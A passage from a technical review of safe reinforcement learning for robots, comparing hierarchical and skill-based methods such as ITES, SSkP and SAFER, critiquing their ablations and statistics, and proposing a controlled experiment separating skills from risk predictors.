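Q is the expected reward, and A penalises subgoals that are too far away to reach in time. P_safe is the cost model's estimate of the probability that a subgoal is safe. Q_c is the expected cost from now until the end of the episode, and λ is the usual multiplier for keeping that cost within the budget. A subgoal therefore has to be safe itself and also keep the episode within the budget.

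ITES uses its world model to train the low-level policy. It picks a random number n below the subgoal interval, simulates the policy for n steps, and uses the cost model to predict whether the last simulated state is safe. The policy learns to get close to the subgoal and to make this state safe. Because n is random, the expected result is the average safety over the whole rollout. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the cost of every simulated state, but training became less stable and the policy less safe, which they attribute to exploding gradients and to prediction errors accumulating over 10 to 20 steps.

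The published ITES algorithm samples a subgoal, samples an action and executes it without first checking it against the world model, although the paper's introduction describes the world model as a check on actions before the robot executes them. The imagined rollouts affect behaviour only through training, so ITES cannot reject a particular action that looks dangerous.

ITES also does not estimate tail risk. Its world model averages the predictions of eight networks. If seven of them place the robot 20 cm from a wall and the eighth places it against the wall, the average is 17.5 cm, which hides the eighth network's prediction of contact. Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, by contrast, requires a policy to be safe in every sampled model. ITES could score each network's rollout separately and take the CVaR over the eight costs, though Gorbov and colleagues did not test this.

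### Success within a cost budget

The harder tasks were two mazes for a four-legged Ant, one C-shaped and one W-shaped, and a task where a seven-jointed arm pushed an object to a target. The Ant incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to a wall, and the arm incurs the same cost for each step the object spends in a hazardous zone. Episodes last up to 500 steps in the mazes and 100 for the arm. The flat baselines included several that combine reward and cost with a multiplier, and SafeDreamer, which plans in a world model. Results are averages over five seeds, and the ± values are presumably standard deviations.

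| Task | Cost budget | ITES: success | ITES: final cost | Most successful flat method: success | Its final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 | 5% | 154 |
| Pushing arm | 25 | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 5% | 54.7 |

ITES was clearly the most successful method in all three tasks, but it didn't have the lowest cost. In the C-shaped maze, CUP, another flat method, and SafeDreamer had lower costs, 6.8 and 13, but neither ever reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these agents mostly stood still. In the W-shaped maze, ITES had the second-highest cost of seven methods. The cost limit there is generous, since it lets the Ant spend 40% of an episode too close to a wall. As with SSkP, the advantage of ITES is that the agent achieves more at an acceptable level of harm.

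In three easier navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, which had a cost budget of 40, ITES earned rewards of 19.6, 18.3 and 8.6, with costs between 21.7 and 33.5. The flat method FOCOPS also stayed within the budget and earned 15.0, 15.2 and 7.6, so ITES had a much smaller lead than in the mazes. The weight on subgoal safety, β₂, was 800 in the harder tasks and 10 in these, which suggests ITES needs considerable tuning for a new robot.

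### Whether the budget held during training

At the end of training, ITES met its budgets on average. The paper's claim that it did so consistently across seeds is doubtful for the C-shaped maze, where the average cost was 15.2 and the standard deviation was 17.3. If this is the spread across the five seeds, at least one exceeded the budget of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 14.

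The cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total steps so far, is the relevant measure of violations during training. A budget of 25 over 500 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.05. Gorbov and colleagues plot the cost rate but base their claim of compliance on final costs, so the claim does not cover the whole of training.

The agent is also likely to commit more violations early on. Before training, it takes 30,000 random steps without protection, equivalent to 60 full maze episodes. After those steps, the cost model for the C-shaped maze identifies only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states, and it takes about 500,000 training steps to become reliable. The multiplier λ cannot prevent the first violations either, because it rises only once the predicted cost exceeds the budget.

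### What the ablations separate

Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with two other methods. The first was HRAC, the hierarchical method ITES builds on, which ignores safety. The second was HRAC-LAG, which they built by adding a cost multiplier to HRAC's high-level policy, because they knew of no other fully trainable method that combined hierarchy with safety. However, Pankayaraj and Varakantham, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, had earlier proposed a hierarchical method for constrained tasks with long episodes or sparse rewards.

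In the C-shaped maze, all three hierarchical methods reached the goal in roughly 90% of episodes, but ITES had 42% less safety cost than HRAC-LAG. Hierarchy alone was therefore enough to solve the maze, and the lower safety cost came from how ITES uses safety information.

Removing the safety terms from one level at a time gave similar results. In this maze, the high-level safety terms substantially reduced both the final cost and the cost rate, and the low-level terms reduced them further and made results more consistent. Because the cost rate covers the whole run, this is the study's best evidence that ITES reduces violations during training. Every version had the same hierarchy, so this is evidence for the safety terms themselves.

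In another comparison, a flat policy without the hierarchy, using ten-step imagined rollouts, had a much higher cost than ITES in one of the Safety Gym tasks. According to Gorbov and colleagues, the flat policy can only avoid harm that occurs within those ten steps, and the world model diverges over longer rollouts. Their explanation is plausible, but the flat policy also lacked ITES's estimate of cost over the rest of the episode. That estimate does not require subgoals, so a fairer test would have given it to both policies.

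Another experiment compared ITES with Safe HIRO, an earlier hierarchical method, on a driving task with its own safety measure, where lower is better. ITES earned a reward of 750 with a safety score of −229, and Safe HIRO earned 216 with −480. Safe HIRO was safer by this measure, but it had extra information because it learned from a cost that reflected the distance to the walls.

### Discovering skills that are already safe

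A designer can also try to keep dangerous skills out of the library. In *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues note that skill-discovery methods encourage dynamic behaviour, much of which may be dangerous. They train a safety critic on the user's definition of safety and use it to restrict the skills during discovery. A high-level policy can then learn new tasks without considering safety. They tested this on simulated manipulation tasks. They promise that any combination of the skills is safe, which is a strong claim because a learned critic can misjudge both a skill and the state in which it ends.

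Some dangers are hard to define in advance, so other researchers rely on human judgement. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses human preferences to guide discovery in simulated rooms with hazards, and reports that in most environments the skills matched human values regardless of the random seed. According to the paper, giving one of the method's weights the wrong sign can produce skills that go against those values. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois et al., 2026) also uses human judgement during discovery instead of constraints that the user defines beforehand.

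### Tests on physical robots

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged Unitree A1 robot discovered skills on its own hardware using a method called URSA. The robot collected five hours of real data, and the policy was trained on imagined rollouts in a world model. The user supplies a cost that is positive only in unsafe states, such as when the robot is not upright, and URSA is designed to keep the expected discounted sum of costs at or below zero for every skill. It adds behaviour to its collection of skills only when the robot is in a safe state.

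This constraint can still allow unsafe steps if safe steps have negative costs. For example, without discounting, ten safe steps with a cost of −0.1 each offset one unsafe step with a cost of 1. A designer who wants to rule out falls should give safe states a cost of zero.

After training, the researchers disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot search its skills for one that still worked. URSA earned more reward than the competing methods in three of five damage scenarios on the real robot, with two runs each. This shows that a varied set of skills helps after an accident, but not that it reduces accidents during learning.

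In *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation* (Ak, Aksoy and Sariel, 2023), a Baxter humanoid stirs particles in a bowl and has three extra skills to keep the bowl from sliding, overturning or spilling. A fixed rule chooses among them. For example, when the bowl has slid 5 cm, the robot stops stirring and pushes it back to within 2 cm of its starting point. This method needs no world model because the robot reacts to problems that have already begun.

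In simulation, stirring alone caused an average of 2.2 spills per episode and moved the bowl 11 cm. Adding the prevention skills reduced these to 0.2 spills and 5 cm, but the robot stirred 36% less. Ak and colleagues also trained a single policy to stir and avoid all three failures. It averaged 0.15 spills per episode and moved the bowl only 2 cm, but it stirred even less and moved the spoon back and forth in a narrow area. Separate skills were no safer than a single policy with the same information about risk, but they have the practical advantage that engineers can add a skill for a new kind of failure without retraining the rest.

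The researchers trained the skills entirely in simulation, starting episodes in risky situations so that the prevention skills could learn from them. They then transferred the skills to the real robot and described the results without counting failures. In two-minute runs, the robot stirred and prevented failures as intended when the bowl was up to about 70% full. With more in the bowl, it got stuck trying to prevent spills, and some particles still popped out.

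## Experiments that isolate the effect of skills

Ak and colleagues tested their stirring robot with either separate skills or a single policy, giving both the same information about failures, and the single policy was about as safe as the separate skills. Few studies allow this comparison. SAFER and SSkP both combine a model of recorded behaviour with information about harm, so their lead over other methods could come from either. Ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component and train the agent again, show more clearly what each component contributes.

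### A learned prior against learning from scratch

PARROT learns from no examples of unsafe actions, so it shows what a learned prior can do with very little risk information. Slack and colleagues also trained a flat agent on their six grasping tasks, using soft actor-critic (SAC) from scratch without recordings. The table gives the number of time steps, out of 50,000, in which the arm touched the container, with standard deviations.

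| Task | SAC from scratch | PARROT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 ± 236 | 6,332 ± 3,026 |
| 2 | 876 ± 117 | 307 ± 291 |
| 3 | 1,055 ± 216 | 13 ± 21 |
| 4 | 2,736 ± 147 | 541 ± 461 |
| 5 | 2,188 ± 405 | 2,414 ± 314 |
| 6 | 756 ± 293 | 932 ± 844 |

PARROT had more violations than SAC in tasks 1, 5 and 6, and fewer in tasks 2, 3 and 4. In tasks 5 and 6 the difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so only task 1 suggests that the prior made training much more dangerous. The reductions in tasks 2, 3 and 4 exceed the standard deviations of both methods. PARROT had slightly more violations over all six tasks (10,539 compared with 9,656), but fewer when task 1 is excluded (4,207 compared with 7,611).

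Slack and colleagues attribute PARROT's violations to the high likelihood it can give to unsafe actions. This is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why PARROT was so much safer than SAC in tasks 2 to 4.

Another likely factor is how often the arm gets near the container. SAC succeeded in only 2.3% of attempts in task 6 and never in the other five tasks, so it may have spent much of its training moving the arm elsewhere. Some of the flat agents that Gorbov and colleagues tested similarly kept their costs low by standing still. PARROT's recordings come from a controller that reaches for the object, so its prior favours movements towards the opening. Prior Explore's results fit this explanation, because it took most of its actions from SAFER's model and still had more violations than SAC in all six tasks.

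In tasks 2 to 4, however, PARROT succeeded more often than SAC and touched the container less. This is the study's best evidence that recorded behaviour can make exploration safer without examples of harm, although PARROT's prior is over single actions rather than skills.

### SAFER without its components

SAFER's main additions to PARROT are a safety variable, which it infers from recent camera images, and contrastive training on unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues tested each without the other. Contextual PARROT has the safety variable but learns only from safe, successful behaviour. Another version, with results reported on tasks 2 and 5, has the contrastive training but no safety variable.

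| Version | Success, task 2 | Success, task 5 | Violations, task 2 | Violations, task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARROT | 12.8% | 33.9% | 307 | 2,414 |
| Safety variable only | 24.2% | 7.3% | 1,576 | 2,796 |
| Contrastive training only | never above 10% | never above 10% | no total given | no total given |
| SAFER, with both | 87.4% | 54.4% | 51 | 1,707 |

(Slack and colleagues write that SAFER succeeded in at least 60% of attempts on both tasks, but their own table gives 54.4% for task 5. The gap to the version without the safety variable is large either way.)

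Neither component worked well alone. With only the safety variable, the arm had five times as many violations as PARROT in task 2. With only contrastive training, it succeeded less often than PARROT, and Slack and colleagues describe its violations as quite high. Examples of unsafe actions therefore seem to help only when the model can also distinguish the situations in which an action is unsafe.

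A possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that a single 48-by-48-pixel image does not always show where the container is relative to the gripper. The same movement could then be safe in one recording and unsafe in another that looks almost identical, and making it less likely in one would make it less likely in both. Sixteen recent images contain more information.

Contextual PARROT is also the closest comparison for the effect of risk information across all six tasks, because it has the same kind of safety variable as SAFER. SAFER had 2,840 violations in total, 85% fewer than contextual PARROT's 18,481. Part of this difference may have other causes, because contextual PARROT used the training settings chosen for PARROT, and SAFER also had a latent range fitted to exclude most unsafe actions.

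Slack and colleagues also simplified the safety variable by treating it as an ordinary vector instead of a random one and dropping the KL term, but training quickly diverged under every setting they tried. Some of SAFER's advantage therefore depends on a modelling choice that stabilizes training but has no direct connection to safety.

### SSkP without its risk predictor

Zhang and Guo compared the full SSkP method with two reduced versions in the Ant and Hopper environments, with five runs for each version. The full method searches for a low-risk skill over six rounds. The first reduced version samples 512 skills from the policy once and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. The second has no risk predictor, so the robot executes whatever skill the policy proposes. This version still uses the skill model learned from the recordings and resembles an ordinary SPiRL agent.

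The full method did best in both environments, and the version without a predictor did worst. In Hopper, one-shot selection briefly improved slightly faster than the full method early in training, then declined. Zhang and Guo report that the full method earned much more reward than one-shot selection with fewer violations. They show the results only as curves of reward against accumulated violations, so it is hard to say how many falls each component prevented.

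A fall ends the episode, so a predictor that prevents falls also increases reward by keeping the robot upright for longer. This could explain why a planner with no reward term still produced better policies.

If predicted risk falls steadily in one direction, the search's advantage over one-shot selection depends on how many latent coordinates affect the risk. The safest of 512 samples lies about 3.0 of the policy's standard deviations along that direction, however many coordinates matter. Six rounds of search get about as far if only one coordinate matters, but about three times as far if all ten matter equally. Even with the search's full 3,072 samples, one-shot selection would reach only about 3.5 standard deviations.

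The search therefore probably did better because it found skills that the policy would rarely propose. In Ant and Hopper, the benefits of finding these skills seem to have outweighed the risk of leaving the training data.

These experiments are good evidence that the risk predictor matters, but they provide little evidence about the effect of skills because all three versions use them. The version without risk information did worst. However, Zhang and Guo did not compare it with a flat agent trained on the same recordings, so it is unknown whether the skills made exploration safer. Gorbov and colleagues' ablations have a similar limitation because they removed safety terms but kept the hierarchy.

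### Less demonstration data

Zhang and Guo also trained SSkP on subsets of its 100,000 recorded transitions. The table again reports the ratio of reward to violations.

| Share of recordings | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 8.86 ± 1.93 |
| Half | 19.30 ± 9.33 | 7.96 ± 1.23 |
| A fifth | 15.09 ± 10.56 | 6.17 ± 1.15 |
| A tenth | 10.06 ± 6.79 | 4.94 ± 0.88 |

The score falls with each reduction in data in both environments. With a tenth of the data, it drops by 57% in Ant and 44% in Hopper. The drop in Hopper is more certain. If the ± values are standard deviations over five runs, it is about four standard errors, compared with 1.7 in Ant.

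The test does not show which component needs the data, because the skill model and the risk predictor both learn from it. The predictor may degrade first. A tenth of the recordings is 10,000 transitions, or about ten episodes if a well-trained robot stays up for 1,000 steps. These episodes may contain only a few falls, and each fall provides at most ten positive examples. Training the skill model on all the recordings and the predictor on a tenth of them, and then the reverse, would separate the two effects.

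### Predicted risk and actual falls

As further evidence for their planner, Zhang and Guo recorded the predicted risk of the sampled skills in each round of the search, once every 100 decisions during training. The average over all 512 skills, the average over the best 64 and the lowest single value all fell from round to round. They levelled off within four rounds in Ant and Cheetah but took more rounds in Hopper. Predicted risk also fell substantially in Humanoid, the hardest environment. An earlier version of this test, in their 2025 preprint, used 100 randomly sampled states and had a similar result.

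Zhang and Guo conclude that the search finds safer skills, but they measure risk with the same predictor whose output the planner minimises. Keeping the skills with the lowest scores will usually lower the scores, even if the predictor has learned nothing about falling. The result therefore shows that the search reduces predicted risk, but it can't show that the robot falls less.

Suppose, for example, that all 512 skills have a true risk of 5%, and that the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the 512 errors is on average about −3.04 percentage points, so the lowest prediction is about 2%. A planner that picks the skill with this prediction appears to cut the risk by more than half, although the true risk is still 5%.

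In practice, some skills are safer than others. Suppose their true risks also vary around 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The skill with the lowest predicted risk then has a prediction of about 0.7%, but its true risk is about 2.9% on average. Selecting it reduces the risk considerably from 5%, but the prediction understates the remaining risk by a factor of about four. The benefit of selection depends on how much of the variation in the predictions reflects real differences in risk, which can't be determined from the predictions alone.

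A neural network's errors are correlated, because similar skills get similar predictions. This weakens the effect in the first round, since 512 similar skills provide fewer chances for an unusually low error. It may strengthen the effect in later rounds, because the search can keep moving towards a region where the network underestimates risk.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a flat method that trains a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure, then checks whether the critic's estimate for a proposed action is below a threshold. The overestimation can offset some of the optimism that selection introduces, but too much would exclude useful actions.

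SAFER's calibration test is more informative in one respect, because it compares the fitted limits with the share of unsafe actions observed in the simulator. However, staying below a limit is a weak form of calibration. An upper limit of 15% on the chance of rain holds even if it never rains, whereas a calibrated 15% forecast requires rain on about 15% of the days with that forecast.

Researchers could check SSkP's risk predictions against actual falls with almost no extra work. They could store every prediction before the robot acts, group the executed skills by predicted risk and count the falls in each group. A run of one million steps would give them roughly 100,000 executed skills to check.

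That would show how far the probabilities are off, but not whether planning prevents falls, since high predictions may only mark states in which every skill is dangerous. To test whether planning helps, the robot could choose at random, at each decision, between the planner's skill and one sampled directly from the policy. If the risk is 2% without planning and 1% with it, about 2,300 executions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With ten-action skills, this takes 46,000 time steps, less than 5% of a training run.

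### The missing flat control

Even a perfect test of SSkP's planner would not show whether the planner needs skills. That would require a comparison with a flat agent that has the same recordings, the same kind of risk predictor and the same search, but applies the predictor and search to single actions. A literature search found no study that makes this comparison. Several come close, but each also changes something else.

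The flat method most similar to SSkP is by Zhang and Guo (2022), who also developed SSkP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a single action in a given state leads to a violation. Like SSkP's predictor, the classifier needs no confirmed safe examples. It learns to distinguish state-action pairs that led to violations from pairs drawn from all of the agent's experience. If its output is F, the estimated risk is F/(1 − F), so an output of 0.2 means a risk of 25%. The agent loses reward in proportion to this risk at every step, and the episode ends early if the risk of the next action exceeds 90%.

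One experiment tested a flat risk predictor on the same four robots, with three runs each and no recordings. It did slightly worse than SMBPO in Ant and Cheetah but better in Hopper and Humanoid. SSkP shows much the same pattern, with worse results than SMBPO in Ant and a higher average in Hopper and Humanoid. This hints that skills may not be essential to SSkP's results.

This evidence is weak because SMBPO's performance varied between experiments. In the 2022 experiments, it earned large rewards in all four environments, including Ant, but in the later experiments it failed to learn a good policy in Ant. The 2022 method also does not search over candidate actions.

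Its early stopping also makes the violation counts hard to compare. A Hopper with a 90% risk of falling is probably already toppling. Ending the simulated episode then prevents a recorded violation, but a real robot would still hit the ground unless something caught it. The 2026 SSkP paper cites this method but does not include it among the three competitors.

Ahmad and colleagues trained a flat policy in their traffic experiments, but it lacked the barrier constraints, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of skills either. A more useful ablation kept the skills and randomly switched off the road-boundary constraints half the time. Success rates fell in every layout, and fell most where vehicles cross paths. This supports the value of the constraints, but the skills were again present throughout, so the ablation does not test their effect.

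### The same safety information with and without skills

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) provides the most closely controlled comparison. It starts with pairs of recorded trajectories, each pair labelled with the trajectory a simulated user prefers. The users have different goals, such as running fast or slowly, but all dislike the same unsafe behaviour. A new task then has a reward that ignores safety, so the preferences are the only source of information about harm.

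The flat approach learns one reward model from all the preferences and adds its weighted output to the new task's reward. The skill approach learns a range of behaviours, or skills, that match different users' preferences, and a high-level policy chooses among them to maximise only the new task's reward. The policy should stay safe because the skills it can choose from are mostly safe.

Lin and Brown tested two versions of the skill approach in six simulated environments with three random seeds. They divided each method's cost by that of an agent trained only on the task reward, and scaled reward so that a method with access to the true safety signal scored 1.

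| Method | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, mixed preferences, equal weights | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Skills, version 1 (Safe-VPL) | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Skills, version 2 (Safe-CPL) | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Flat, preferences about safety only | 0.01 | 1.04 |

With the same mixed preferences, using skills gave a lower average cost and a higher reward, but the cost advantage was not consistent across tasks. It came mainly from two running tasks, where the flat agent's costs varied widely between seeds. In two other environments all the methods had zero cost, and in a reaching task Safe-VPL had a higher cost than the flat agent (0.166 compared with 0.101).

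The last row matters most for judging whether skills themselves add safety. When the preferences concerned only safety, a flat agent had the lowest average cost of the four. Skills seem to have helped by handling preferences that mix safety with personal goals. The flat agent was very sensitive to the weight between the two rewards and did worse when one user supplied ten times as much data as the others, while the skill approach barely changed. This practical advantage would disappear for a robot with a clear safety signal, such as a fall sensor.

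The study also leaves out violations during training, because in the main experiments the agents learn the new tasks from recordings and act only after training. The high-level policy can switch skills at every time step, so these results do not cover the danger of committing to ten actions in advance.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

A direct test would independently vary whether the agent chooses actions or skills and what risk information it uses. The table shows which of the agents needed for this test Zhang and Guo have already trained.

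| Unit of choice | No risk predictor | Risk predictor and search |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | missing | missing |
| Ten-action skills, executed in full | Ant and Hopper only | SSkP |
| Ten-action skills, new choice at every step | missing | missing |

All six agents would learn from the same recordings, so the demonstrator's falls would not affect the differences between their totals. The single-action agents would use the same networks with a skill length of one, including a prior over single actions. In the last row, the robot would execute only the first action of each skill and then choose again, much as Lu and colleagues' planner does. This would separate the benefit of coherent behaviour from the danger of committing to a whole skill.

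*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) makes a comparison that a safety study could copy. It tests the algorithm RLPD against a version that differs only in choosing five actions at a time. The paper argues that coherent action sequences from recordings help an agent move through its environment, whereas random actions often keep it near the start. Wider exploration could either increase or reduce accidents, so a safety study would also need to count them.

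A skill's risk covers ten actions, so the flat agent's single-action predictor should estimate the chance of a fall within ten steps too. Otherwise the flat agent would get a much later warning. The flat agent would also search ten times as often, which takes more computation and creates more chances for the selection effect to occur. Running it both with the full search and with a tenth of the samples would show how much the extra search matters.

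In theory, the flat agent should do well. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) points out that an agent committed to a sequence of actions cannot react partway through, so its best achievable reward is never higher than that of an agent choosing single actions. The same reasoning applies to the risk of a fall, because an agent that chooses at every step could carry out the ten actions of a skill or change course partway. If skills do make exploration safer, it must be because they make learning easier or because their risk is easier to predict.

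The experiment should count falls over the same number of training steps for each agent, and report reward as well so that a robot that stands still does not look like a success. Suppose the flat agent falls 1,000 times without a predictor and 600 times with one, while the skill agent falls 900 times without one and 540 times with one. Skills would then reduce falls by 10% with or without the predictor, and the predictor would reduce them by 40% for either agent. If the skill agent with a predictor fell only 300 times instead of 540, combining the two would prevent more falls than their separate effects predict, as the case for planning over skills implies.

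Five runs per agent would probably be too few. The standard deviation of SSkP's score is 22% of the average in Hopper and 68% in Ant. If the number of falls varies as much, we would need about 19 runs per agent in Hopper and about 180 in Ant to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two agents.
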